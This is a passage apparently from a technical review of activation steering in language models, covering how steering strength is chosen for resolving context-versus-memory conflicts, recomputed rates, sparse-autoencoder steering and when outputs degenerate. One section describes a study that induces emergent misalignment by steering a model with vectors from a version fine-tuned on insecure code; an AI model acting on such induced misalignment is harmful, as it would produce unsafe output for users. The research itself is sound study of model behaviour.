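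Exact match is a stricter test because a single extra word makes an output fail. At +30, 66% of Gemma's outputs on PopQA passed it at the best layer, so most answers had no extra text even though recall steering raised perplexity sharply. Some of that rise may come from unexpected answers rather than broken text, because the true answer is improbable after a passage that contradicts it and an instruction to copy. But a false answer copied from a vague sentence is also unexpected, and steering toward copying raised perplexity only slightly.

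The paper is unclear about how many questions the sweeps used. Its method description gives 300 per dataset for the sweeps over layers and strengths and 2,000 for the overall trends, but its limitations section mentions only 50 per benchmark. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with 300 questions and 7 with 50. The large contrasts would exceed the sampling error in either case, but small differences between layers or positions might not.

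The wide spacing between the tested strengths is a more serious limit. In the ContextFocus sweep, the share of looping outputs rose from 0.2% to 52.9% when the strength doubled. Farahani and colleagues tested no strengths between 30 and 100, a more than threefold gap, so the entire decline from usable to collapsed text could occur within that range. The tenfold gap between 3 and 30 could also contain a strength that restores recall with a much smaller increase in perplexity.

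## How the usable range varies with model, dataset and vector

A strength that works on one set of questions can ruin the output on another, even with the same model, steering vector and steered token. In tests by Lou and colleagues, raising the strength from 1.8 to 2.0 made most of Llama-3.1-8B's remaining usable outputs invalid on one test set, but less than 1% on another.

### One recipe in four models

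Lou and colleagues steered four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each with its own vector. In each model, they picked the layer where the average activations with and without a passage differed most in direction. This was layer 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3-8B. They steered only the last token of the prompt and chose the strengths on validation questions. The table shows the results on NQ-Swap.

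| Model | Memorised answers, unsteered | Steered toward memory | Context answers, unsteered | Steered toward context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 56.8% | 49.4% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5% | 54.6% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.8% | 80.9% | 52.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.2% | 59.0% | 45.8% | 60.2% |

The gain toward memory ranged from 8.1 points for Qwen to 48.1 for Gemma. Qwen moved further toward the context than toward memory, while the other three models moved further toward memory. So even with the same method, which direction responds more to steering depends on the model. Lou and colleagues do not report the lengths of their vectors or activations, so Gemma may just have been steered more strongly.

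Adjusting the strength can't always make up for adding a steering vector in the wrong place. With the strength chosen separately for each position, 80.9% of Gemma's answers came from memory when the vector was added at the end of the layer, but only 33.8% did when it was added partway through, before the feed-forward network.

How much steering can help also depends on the strength of the evidence in the prompt. With the weakest of four levels of contextual evidence, Llama-3.1-8B gave the context's answer 49.4% of the time without steering, and steering toward the context added 6.1 percentage points. With the strongest level, it gave the context's answer 73.5% of the time without steering, and steering added 1.3 points.

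As the strength moved from negative to positive, the average share of context answers fell smoothly and the share of memorised answers rose. In between, the response to a given question often combined both answers, as in the Ninja Turtles example. Mistral's answer to a question about a Romanian politician's citizenship changed from "Cambodia" to "Romania and Cambodia" to "Romania" as steering toward memory increased.

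### Rates that leave out invalid outputs

Lou and colleagues tested whether a vector transfers by applying Llama-3.1-8B's NQ-Swap vector to four other test sets. MacNoise contains rewritten passages. ParaConflict contains coherent passages built around a false fact, for example that the fighter Conor McGregor plays basketball. CounterFact contains altered facts, such as a person's citizenship. MemoTrap contains instructions to end a familiar saying with a different word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow", and the requested word counts as the context answer.

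For each test set, the paper reports the share of target answers at the selected strength and its neighbours, along with the number of "valid" outputs, a term it does not define. Its scoring rules keep empty and off-topic responses in the total, but the rates in this comparison must exclude invalid outputs. At a strength of −1.6 on MacNoise, for example, the paper reports 21.1% context answers and 147 valid outputs. If that rate covered all 1,047 items, there would be 221 context answers, more than the number of valid outputs.

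Multiplying each rate by the number of valid outputs gives the number of context answers. Dividing that number by the unsteered count gives a rate over all items. This assumes that the unsteered count covers the whole test set and no invalid output contains a usable answer.

| Strength toward context | MacNoise: valid outputs | Reported rate | Rate over all items | ParaConflict: valid outputs | Reported rate | Rate over all items |
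|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,047 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 1,711 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| −1.0 | 855 | 42.2% | 34.5% | 1,578 | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| −1.2 | 796 | 43.1% | 32.8% | 1,528 | 96.8% | 86.4% |
| −1.4 | 706 | 43.8% | 29.5% | 1,292 | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| −1.6 | 147 | 21.1% | 3.0% | 1,280 | 98.6% | 73.8% |
| −1.8 | 124 | 23.4% | 2.8% | 1,264 | 98.3% | 72.6% |

On MacNoise, the reported gain at the selected strength of −1.4 is 16.5 points. Over all items, the gain at that strength is 2.2 points, about the size of the sampling error, and the mildest strength in the table gives the largest gain, 7.2 points. The number of valid outputs falls by four-fifths between −1.4 and −1.6.

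ParaConflict has no such sharp drop between −1.4 and −1.8, but it loses 236 valid outputs between −1.2 and −1.4. Over that step, the reported rate rises while the rate over all items falls below the unsteered rate. An operator who looked only at the reported rates would see them level off near 100%.

Steering toward memory produced a similar sharp drop on MacNoise. The number of valid outputs fell slowly from 849 at a strength of 1.2 to 689 at 1.8, then to 159 at 2.0. The share of memorised answers over all items fell from 57.7% at 1.2 to 46.3% at 1.8, about the same as the 46.7% without steering, and then to 9.5% at 2.0. On ParaConflict, the share stayed between 79.3% and 84.4% at the same five strengths, compared with 15.9% without steering. At least 97% of outputs were valid at each strength, so this plateau is not an artefact of invalid outputs.

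The next table gives the same calculation for every selected strength.

| Test set | Direction | Selected strength | Unsteered | Reported rate | Rate over all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | Memory | 1.6 | 15.9% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| MacNoise | Memory | 1.6 | 46.7% | 72.4% | 51.8% |
| MemoTrap | Memory | 2.8 | 67.0% | 85.6% | 63.8% |
| CounterFact | Memory | 3.0 | 36.1% | 48.1% | 34.9% |
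| ParaConflict | Context | −1.4 | 81.8% | 98.8% | 74.6% |
| MacNoise | Context | −1.4 | 27.3% | 43.8% | 29.5% |
| MemoTrap | Context | −2.0 | 30.1% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| CounterFact | Context | −1.0 | 60.8% | 63.0% | 58.5% |

All eight reported rates are higher with steering than without it. When the rates are calculated over all items, four are higher and four are lower. Only two of the gains are large, one from steering toward memory on ParaConflict and the other from steering toward context on MemoTrap.

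Lou and colleagues write that they did not choose a new strength for each test set, but the selected strengths differ between sets. In every case, the selected strength has the highest reported rate among those shown. Choosing by that rate would favour steering too strongly, as the memorisation ratio does, because both calculations exclude broken outputs.

These recomputed rates are accurate only if the assumption about invalid outputs holds. The number of invalid outputs grows with strength in both directions on all four datasets, which suggests that most are empty or degenerate. But a drop as sudden as the one on MacNoise could also come from a technical fault, such as a run that stopped early. Another table in the same paper gives 34.1%, not 43.8%, for steering toward the context with this vector on MacNoise. The 34.1% is close to the recomputed 34.5% at a strength of −1.0, so it may be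 a rate over all items at a milder strength.

### Questions that no strength fixes

For some questions the usable range is empty. Lou and colleagues give an example in which a passage places the George V Coast, which is in Antarctica, in Africa. When asked which continent the coast is in, the model answered "Africa" at every steering strength from 0 to 3.0. At 3.0 it added a fluent remark about the region's "unique geology and geography", but its answer still came from the passage.

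In other cases, steering never produced the intended answer alone. When Lou and colleagues steered toward a passage that had the *Titanic* sinking in Saint Petersburg, every output named both Saint Petersburg and the North Atlantic. By a strength of −1.0, the sentence had become ungrammatical and named Saint Petersburg twice. Asked about the singer of "White Wedding", the model initially gave the passage's false answer, Dido. Steering toward memory added the true answer, Billy Idol, but did not remove Dido, and they write that larger strengths led to repetition or unrelated explanation.

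Steering can also produce an answer that matches neither the model's original answer nor the context. When asked what college the characters in *Gossip Girl* attend, the model first said Yale. The passage falsely gave the answer as St Pancras International, a London railway station. When steered toward the context, the model instead named the characters' high school.

These cases resemble the three-token example with a large initial gap, in which filler becomes more likely than both answers before the intended answer can become the most likely. They were chosen to illustrate failures, so they do not show how common such questions are.

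### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A difference of means may combine the choice of source with other differences between the two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a long list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given token. It then rebuilds the activation from the nonzero ones:

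h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b

Each fᵢ is the fixed direction of one feature, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. For Llama-3-8B, the autoencoder expands 4,096 numbers into 131,072 features. Ideally each feature has one meaning, so an operator can steer with only the relevant ones.

Zhao and colleagues use this in a method called SpARE. They record the features at the last token of the prompt, separately for prompts where the model followed the passage and where it answered from memory. They keep the features that best predict the choice and note each one's average value. To steer toward memory, SpARE subtracts context features and adds memory features, but only as far as those averages:

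- **Subtracting:** if a context feature averages 2 and is at 3 on the current prompt, SpARE subtracts 2. If it is at 1, SpARE subtracts 1.
- **Adding:** if a memory feature averages 4 and is at 1, SpARE adds 3. If it is already at 5, SpARE adds nothing.

It then multiplies the whole edit by the strength α. The edit's size therefore varies between prompts even when α is fixed, and it is smaller for prompts that already have the desired features.

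Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE at strengths from 1.0 to 3.0 in steps of 0.2. They chose 2 for Llama-3-8B and 2.2 for Llama-2-7B. For Gemma-2-9B, they chose 3 toward the context and 1.8 toward memory. Since 3 was the top of the search range they describe, a higher strength might have worked better for steering Gemma toward the context. These values do not measure the total amount of steering, because SpARE steers four layers in the Llama models and six in Gemma.

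They scored the results by exact match. On NQ-Swap, steering towards the context raised Llama-3-8B's share of context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%, and steering the other way raised its share of memorised answers from 26.6% to 47.5%. On MacNoise, the same shares rose from 69.4% to 92.2% and from 19.0% to 30.7%. The unsteered rates on MacNoise differ greatly from those of Lou and colleagues, partly because the prompts contain three worked examples that set the answer format.

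Steering worked well when the edit both subtracted and added features, but neither step worked alone at the same strength. With subtraction alone, the output never exactly matched either the context answer or the memorised one. Addition alone did worse than no steering. A safe strength for one vector is therefore a poor guide to the safe strength for another, even one built from the same features.

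In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got better results by steering with fewer features. They steered each candidate feature on its own, recorded which other features became more active, and kept the features that many others activated. This left 8 to 15 features for each model, while earlier methods could need more than 50 in a single layer. They tested only questions where the unsteered model had ignored the passage. On NQ-Swap, Gemma-2-9B switched to the context answer on 79.3% of these questions, compared with 69.5% under SpARE.

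Each feature's steering strength is a multiple of the highest value that the feature reaches in normal text. The chosen multiples were between 0.9 and 1.5 across three models and two test sets. The raw strengths vary much more. On MacNoise, the strength was 0.9 × 88.5, or about 80, for Gemma's most active feature and 1.2 × 2.166, or about 2.6, for Llama-3-8B's. Scaling by each feature's maximum removes most of this thirtyfold difference.

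Zhang and colleagues describe their strength curves as "roughly single-peaked". Multiples that were too small left many answers unchanged, and ones that were too large could stop the model from responding normally. When they steered with one feature at a time, they used multiples of 2.0 or 3.0, about twice those they used for whole sets. This makes sense if the peak depends on the total steering strength, since features that point in similar directions add up. They did not always use the multiple at the peak, because some of these peak multiples had side effects on other questions.

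They also tested whether their settings transferred to FaithEval, a set of questions with passages written to support false answers. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage on 48.0% of these questions. This fell to 13.1% with the SpARE settings from NQ-Swap and 11.1% with those from MacNoise, although SpARE had helped on both of those test sets. Gemma scored 52.0% without steering, and 50.6% and 60.4% with its two SpARE settings. Their own method scored between 58% and 61% for all three models. They chose the SpARE settings for Llama-3.1-8B themselves because Zhao and colleagues had not used that model, so better settings may exist.

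### Setting a value instead of adding a vector

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, control the choice of source by replacing one component of the activation. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey instructions such as "Ignore the context". They then trained a direction u of length 1 so that swapping the component along u between two prompts, identical except for the instruction, would swap the answers. To steer without an instruction, they remove the existing component and put in a chosen value c:

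h' = h − (u · h)u + cu

Suppose u is (1, 0) and the activations for two prompts are (2, 5) and (−3, 5). Setting c to 6 turns both into (6, 5), whereas adding 6u would give (8, 5) and (3, 5). Replacement pushes the second prompt further than the first. A prompt already near the target hardly moves, so starting closer to the context can't make it overshoot. But a very large c would still swamp the rest of the activation, just as a large α does.

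They used validation questions to choose c = 6 for following the context and c = −6 for answering from memory, and steered the last token of the prompt at layer 16. They count a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer both when steered toward the context and when steered toward memory. The fine-tuned model did this on 83% of questions with steering and no instruction, compared with 95% with the instruction. The direction, which was trained on the fine-tuned model, transferred fairly well to the ordinary chat version, where it worked on 73% of questions even though that version had no training on the task.

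When the prompt contained no examples, the same direction scored 0% on the base model, which has no training to follow instructions. With ten examples, steering the base model worked better than giving it an instruction. So whether a setting works at all can depend on the prompt's format.

Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Their main results use only the two chosen values for Llama, so they do not show how wide the usable range is. When Lou and colleagues ran the method on NQ-Swap, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of context answers by only 2.9 points and its share of memorised answers by 19.8.

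### A plateau from 0.5 to 2.0

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found stable results over a fourfold range of strengths. They studied prompts whose passages contradict each other, where models tend to rely too much on the first passage. To build the vector, they ran the model on each passage separately, averaged the activations, subtracted the activation for the combined prompt and rescaled the difference to length 1. The vector pushes the model to use all the passages more evenly rather than steering it between memory and context.

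One study tested Llama-3.1-8B at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, adding the vector either to the first generated token or to every generated token. Accuracy on questions that required reasoning rose as strength increased to 1.5 and changed little at 2.0. The study recommends a strength between 1.0 and 1.5.

A push of length 2 is probably small compared with the activation, but Yang and colleagues do not report activation lengths. Steering every generated token at a strength of 1 still raised accuracy on questions about facts that change over time from 19.5% to 38.7%.

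The sweep did not measure loops or truncation. Accuracy is an indirect check on both, because the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before a marked final answer, and an output that looped or stopped early would usually not reach that answer. For summaries, the sweep measured only how evenly the text drew on the passages, which would not reveal a loop. The results support a plateau in accuracy up to a strength of 2.0, but where it ends is unknown.

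### When a sweep finds a cliff

The contrast between MacNoise and ParaConflict shows that the prompt can affect the strength at which output suddenly degenerates. One possible reason is that MacNoise prompts end with a question and the word "Answer:", whereas the other three test sets use an unfinished sentence, such as "Conor McGregor plays the sport of". An unfinished sentence leaves few plausible next words, so a filler or end token probably starts further below the top word in probability and needs stronger steering to overtake it. MemoTrap and CounterFact fit this explanation, since more than 70% of their outputs were still valid at a strength of 3.0 toward memory. But MacNoise also has longer passages than some of the others, and nobody has tested the two differences separately.

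The usable strength also depends on how many tokens are steered. Zhang and colleagues tested SpARE on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.4% without steering and 64.3% when they steered only the last prompt token with the NQ-Swap or MacNoise settings. When they steered every token with the same settings, it scored 26.3% and 30.1%, close to guessing, and the output turned into fragments of web addresses. With Zhang and colleagues' own smaller sets of features, the score stayed above 62% even when every token was steered. A strength that is harmless on one token can therefore ruin the output when applied to all of them, though a cleaner vector can be applied to more tokens before this happens. ContextFocus, which also steers every generated token, broke down at twice its chosen strength.

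Some plateaus result from how a study calculates its rates. With steering toward the context on ParaConflict, the reported rate stays between 96.8% and 98.8%, while the rate over all items falls from 89.4% to 72.6%. Other plateaus may end beyond the last strength tested. On MacNoise, a sweep toward memory that stopped at a strength of 1.8 would have shown a gradual loss of valid outputs but not the collapse at the next step.

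## Evidence from steering other behaviours, and what changes inside the model

Researchers have found that strong steering causes loops, near-empty replies and incoherence when it targets tone, reading level, personas or compassion, so the breakdown in the ContextFocus sweep is probably not specific to steering toward the context. A common explanation is that strong steering moves activations outside the range that the later layers learned to handle, but measurements inside the models only partly support this.

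### Coherent outputs at three strengths

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to get one steering vector per layer, then added these vectors to the original model at its first 16 layers. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of responses to 313 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and responses scoring above 50 passed. The prompts ask for harmful content, but a clear refusal can score as highly as an answer.

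| Strength | Outputs that passed | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 94.1 |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 4 of 313 | 4.3 |

At a steering strength of 3, one output began with the same formatting marker four times in a row. At 5, the output for the same prompt began with a line-break tag and two end-of-text markers, and both outputs scored close to zero.

Most of the failed outputs seem to have failed completely. If the 63 passing outputs at a strength of 3 averaged between 75 and 94, the other 250 averaged 9 to 14. Cao and colleagues warn that their figures do not establish a phase transition, meaning an abrupt change of state at a critical strength. A smooth rise in the chance of failure per token could also produce a fall this steep.

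A strength of 3 did no such damage in another of their tests, where all 313 outputs passed. That test added vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code at four later layers. The two tests used different vectors and different layers, so either could explain the different results. The number of layers probably matters, because each layer adds to the activations it receives from the layer before. The difference between the two models at the sixteenth layer therefore already includes what the earlier layers contributed, so steering at all 16 layers adds much of the same shift many times.

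### Fifty behaviours and the size of the example set

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours, from writing in capital letters to imitating Marie Curie. They steered at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated each response for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question. As strength increased, behaviour scores typically rose to a peak at a low to moderate strength and then fell, much like the share of context answers in the ContextFocus sweep. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

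The paper is less consistent about which kinds of behaviour respond best. It describes the sweep as peaking lower for personality traits than for personas such as pirates, but later reports averages of 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas. The rise and fall is therefore better supported than any ranking of behaviours.

The best strength also depended on how many examples Bas and Novak used to build the vector. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose and broke down at higher strengths. Bas and Novak illustrate this with a vegan persona at strengths from 1 to 10, and attribute the difference to the greater stability of vectors built from more data.

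Vector length may explain part of it. If v is an average of N independent, noisy differences, its expected squared length is:

(length of v)² = (length of the true difference)² + noise / N

Suppose the true difference has length 4 and the noise term is 400. Ten examples give a vector of length 7.5, with only 29% of its squared length coming from the true difference. With 200 examples, the length is 4.2 and the true difference accounts for 89% of its square. At the same nominal strength, the first vector pushes 1.8 times as hard, and most of that push goes in irrelevant directions. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that the raw difference shrank as the set grew. A comparison at equal relative strength would show how much of the benefit of a larger set comes from a better direction and how much from a shorter vector.

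The noise term also suggests that the benefit should fade once a set is large enough. In preliminary tests, Braun and colleagues found that the direction of their vectors settled after about 100 pairs of examples. This is consistent with the stable direction of the much larger ContextFocus sets.

It is unclear whether the right strength can be predicted from the vector alone. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no correlation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the success of steering (r = −0.045). But they describe this separation both as a difference in activations and as a difference in trait scores, so the result does not show that vector length is irrelevant.

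### Summaries steered in both directions

Braun and colleagues steered news summaries toward simpler language with positive strengths and more complex language with negative ones. GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1 on three scales.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the article | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
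| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Quality fell by similar amounts in both steering directions, although they have opposite effects on the language. In this test, the damage depended mainly on the steering strength. Simplicity had already reached its maximum at a strength of 0.5, and raising the strength from 1 to 2 lowered fluency by 0.48 without making the text any simpler.

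Braun and colleagues describe two stages of breakdown. The model first invents facts that suit the steering direction, and at higher strengths it repeats words associated with that direction. For example, one article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its flights in Ukrainian airspace. When steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, Llama-3.2-1B wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". In the Harry Potter example from the ContextFocus study, the model likewise invented a prophecy before it began to loop.

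A check of 25 summaries per setting supports the first stage. In the 1-billion-parameter model's summaries, the checkers found 4 contradictions of the source without sentiment steering and 9 at a strength of 1.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rose from 1 to 4. The averages in the table do not show invention appearing before broken text, since fluency fell more than faithfulness between strengths of 1 and 1.5. But those averages come from steering reading level, which led to fewer inventions than steering sentiment did.

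Across thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction substantially degraded the summaries. Summaries from larger models degraded less, perhaps because these models have more layers that can reduce the effect of steering. However, the comparison used raw strengths, so relative strength may also have differed between models.

### How far activations move

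In their honesty and compassion tests, Herbster and colleagues also measured what happened inside Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B as they increased the strength from 1 to 5. One unit of strength is the gap between the average activations for the two behaviours along the steering direction. A strength of 1 therefore moves a typical dishonest activation to the honest average, and a strength of 5 moves it past that average by four times the gap.

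They express the overshoot as a target distance:

target distance = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the activation's position along the steering direction, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that position for honest or compassionate responses. If the gap were 10 standard deviations, strengths of 1, 2 and 5 would move a typical dishonest activation to target distances of 0, 10 and 40. A second measure, L2 divergence, is the length of the whole change in the activation.

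When the same vector was added to every token, both measures grew with the steering strength. In Qwen, the target distance reached about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. Much of this growth is arithmetic, because adding a longer vector moves the activation further. The measurements show that strong steering takes activations far beyond the positions they normally occupy, but not that this displacement causes the breakdown.

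Cross-entropy under the unsteered, well-prompted model is more informative because the arithmetic does not determine it. For compassion in Llama, it was lowest near a strength of 2, which also gave the best balance of compassion and coherence, so moderate steering brought the text closer to what the well-prompted model would write without steering. For honesty in Llama, and for both behaviours in Qwen, cross-entropy rose at higher strengths.

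Output can also degrade over the course of a conversation when the steering strength is fixed. In ten-turn conversations with Llama steered toward compassion at a strength of 2, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn. In five-turn conversations steered toward honesty at a strength of 4, the share stayed below 5%. The rise may be because each reply becomes part of the next prompt, so repetition in one turn makes more repetition likely. A strength chosen by testing single replies may therefore be too high for a long conversation.

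### Shorter and longer output

Excessive steering can shorten or lengthen output, and the same method can have different effects in different models. The ContextFocus examples stopped in the middle of a name or sentence, and the example from Cao and colleagues at a strength of 5 was almost empty. In Llama-3.3-70B, strong steering toward compassion nearly tripled response length, while steering toward honesty left it stable. In Qwen3.6-27B, adding the same vector to every token did not lengthen responses for either behaviour.

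The vector's content does not seem enough to explain the difference. In Qwen, the vector did not lengthen the output, even though it was built from the contrast between compassionate and dismissive replies, and unsteered compassionate replies were much longer. A monitor that checks only for unusually short replies, or only for unusually long ones, will miss some breakdowns.

### The out-of-range hypothesis

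Training adjusts a model's later layers to work with the activations its earlier layers produce. It does not directly shape how those later layers respond to activations that never occur in training. According to the hypothesis, moderate steering keeps the activation close enough to those that do occur for the later layers to use it, whereas strong steering moves it to a region where their output is unreliable.

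Xu and colleagues state this as two assumptions. The first is that, for inputs the model handles well, activations almost always lie close to a region called the activation manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the full activation space. The second is that the later layers' ability to decode an activation never improves as the activation moves away from that region. Averaging this ability over many inputs gives the validity factor D(m) in their equations.

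Steering in a straight line can move activations out of the region they naturally occupy. Suppose a model represented the days of the week as points around a circle of radius 10. A straight line between two opposite points passes through the centre, 10 units from every natural activation, while a path around the circle stays within the region. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared these two kinds of path using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Steering along a curved surface fitted to the activations moved the model's answers smoothly from one concept to the next, while steering in a straight line produced answer probabilities far from those the model normally gives. This is evidence that the shape of the natural region matters, but the test covered paths between concepts, not loops or truncation in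 long text.

Xu and colleagues' fitted curves provide indirect support. The model's ability to give a usable answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. They found the same pattern when they scaled changes to the model's weights instead of adding a vector, so the breakdown may come from large internal changes in general. But they inferred the validity factor from output probabilities and did not measure distance from the manifold. They also acknowledge that their assumption of a well-structured manifold may fail for very large or diverse models.

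Herbster and colleagues found that in Qwen, two methods that limit how far activations move kept text coherent at every strength tested, while the uniform push made coherence collapse at high strengths. This fits the hypothesis, but those two methods also leave many tokens unsteered, which could itself help keep the text coherent.

### Evidence that would count against it

Leaving the set of natural activations is not enough by itself to break the text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. A model with a limited prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a steered activation almost surely misses them all. The proof assumes that the network uses smooth functions and started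 training from random weights. It covers difference-of-means vectors and does not require a large steering strength, so it applies to fluent settings as well as broken ones. The hypothesis therefore has to be about how far an activation lies from the natural ones, which the proof does not measure.

Distance along the steering direction does not predict the breakdown well either. In Qwen, steering toward honesty at a strength of 5 moved activations about 50 standard deviations past the honest average, but the text still scored 93 for coherence, compared with 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt. If activations can move that far with little loss of coherence, testing the hypothesis requires a measure of distance that reflects what the later layers are sensitive to. Without one, its supporters could explain any result by saying that activations were near enough when the text was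 fluent and too far away when it broke down.

A fair test would choose that measure in advance and use it to predict which outputs fail. It would count against the hypothesis if outputs often looped while activations stayed well within the natural range, or if two vectors that moved activations equally far outside that range did very different amounts of damage. The second result would suggest that the damage depends on the vector's direction, for example because it raises the probability of filler or end tokens.

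This test is useful at strengths just above the best operating point, where the explanations' predictions can differ, but not at very large strengths, where normalisation alone makes the output independent of the prompt. For context steering, that means measuring activations between strengths of 2 and 3 in the ContextFocus sweep, where many context answers disappeared but few outputs looped.

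## Procedures for choosing or adapting the strength, compared

No formula gives a good steering strength in advance, so operators must find one by testing. The simplest procedure is to use the same strength for all prompts. Other methods vary the strength from token to token or repair the activation after steering, but researchers have tried few of these on knowledge conflicts.

### A two-step rule for a fixed strength

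Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule from their theory. The first step is to find α*, the largest strength before the output clearly degenerates. The second is to choose, among the strengths from 0 to α*, the one that produces the most of the wanted behaviour while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The researchers acknowledge that the rule narrows the search but that a search is still needed.

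They give two signs that a strength is above α*: the probability concentrates on a few tokens, or the output hardly depends on the prompt. An operator can check for the second sign without labelled answers by giving the steered model several unrelated prompts and comparing its next-token probabilities. For context steering, though, these signs probably appear too late, because in the ContextFocus examples the model began cutting names short and repeating itself while it was still using the passage. Counting broken answers directly is a safer basis for α*.

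They suggest defining the quality budget as a limit on the increase in cross-entropy. Their quadratic law then gives a rough first guess at the strength. If a strength of 0.5 raises cross-entropy on ordinary text by 0.01, the predicted increase at strength α is 0.04 × α², so a limit of 0.1 allows a strength of about 1.6. The law is accurate only near zero, so the operator still has to measure the increase at 1.6. Damage to ordinary text may also be a poor guide to damage on conflict questions.

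### The rule applied to the ContextFocus sweep

Suppose an operator allows at most 1% of outputs to loop and at most 25% to contain neither answer. The second limit is below the unsteered model's 33.5% because a strength of 1 already cuts that share to 22.0%. With a limit of 33.5%, new damage could raise the share by 11 points without being noticed.

Strengths of 1 and 2 meet both limits, and strengths of 3 and 4 break both, so α* is 2 on this grid. The second step also selects 2, because 70.8% of outputs gave the context answer at that strength, compared with 60.3% at a strength of 1.

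The selected strength depends on what the operator limits and maximises. If the operator loosened the loop limit to 5%, set no limit on outputs with neither answer, and used the memorisation ratio as the target, the same rule would select a strength of 3. Both versions still need a separate check for outputs that are cut off after the right name.

### How much sampling error matters

The standard error of a measured rate p from n questions is:

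standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the 70.8% rate is about 1.7 points if the sweep used 737 questions, as its caption states, or 1.4 points if it used 1,000, which fits the published percentages better. In both cases, the lead of 10.5 points over the rate at a strength of 1 is more than four times the standard error of the difference. If the rates at two strengths had differed by only a point or two, the sweep could not have shown which was better, and the lower strength would have been the safer choice.

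Comparing strengths question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference, since each strength is tested on the same questions. Suppose that raising the strength from 1 to 2 switches the model to the context answer on 150 of 1,000 questions and away from it on 45. The net gain is 10.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.1.

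Rare failures take more data to rule out. If a fraction q of all outputs would loop, the chance of seeing no loops in 737 outputs is (1 − q)^737, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 0.4%. Seeing no loops in 737 outputs is therefore compatible with a true rate of one in 250. For n outputs without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such outputs. At a strength of 2, the sweep's 0.2% probably represents two loops in 1,000 outputs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. This is enough to show that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is below 0.5%.

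### What a grid in whole steps can hide

The strength at which 1% of outputs loop is between 2 and 3. If the looping share grew exponentially between those strengths, it passed 1% at about 2.5. But interpolation can miss a sudden change. In the MacNoise test by Lou and colleagues, four-fifths of the remaining valid outputs disappeared between strengths of −1.4 and −1.6. Testing only whole-number strengths would have placed that drop no more precisely than between −1 and −2.

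Extra runs at strengths of 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75 would show how much margin a strength of 2 leaves before the output degenerates. The margin matters because the strength at which this happens can change with the prompt format, the number of steered tokens and the length of the conversation.

A grid's highest strength can also be too low. Herbster and colleagues used a version of the two-step rule. They chose the layer and strength with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept at least 90% of the coherence of an unsteered, well-prompted model. Several of the chosen strengths were the highest they tried, including 5 for steering Qwen toward honesty, so the best strength in those cases may be above the grid's range.

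Testing more strengths tends to inflate the best measured result, because that result is partly luck. If five strengths all had a true rate of 70%, and the operator tested each on 737 different questions, the highest of the five measurements would be about 2 points too high on average. Using the same questions for every strength reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. A strength may also pass the failure limit only because the sample happened to contain few failures. After choosing a strength, the operator should therefore measure both its benefit and its failures on new questions that resemble the expected use.

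### Comparing methods at equal coherence

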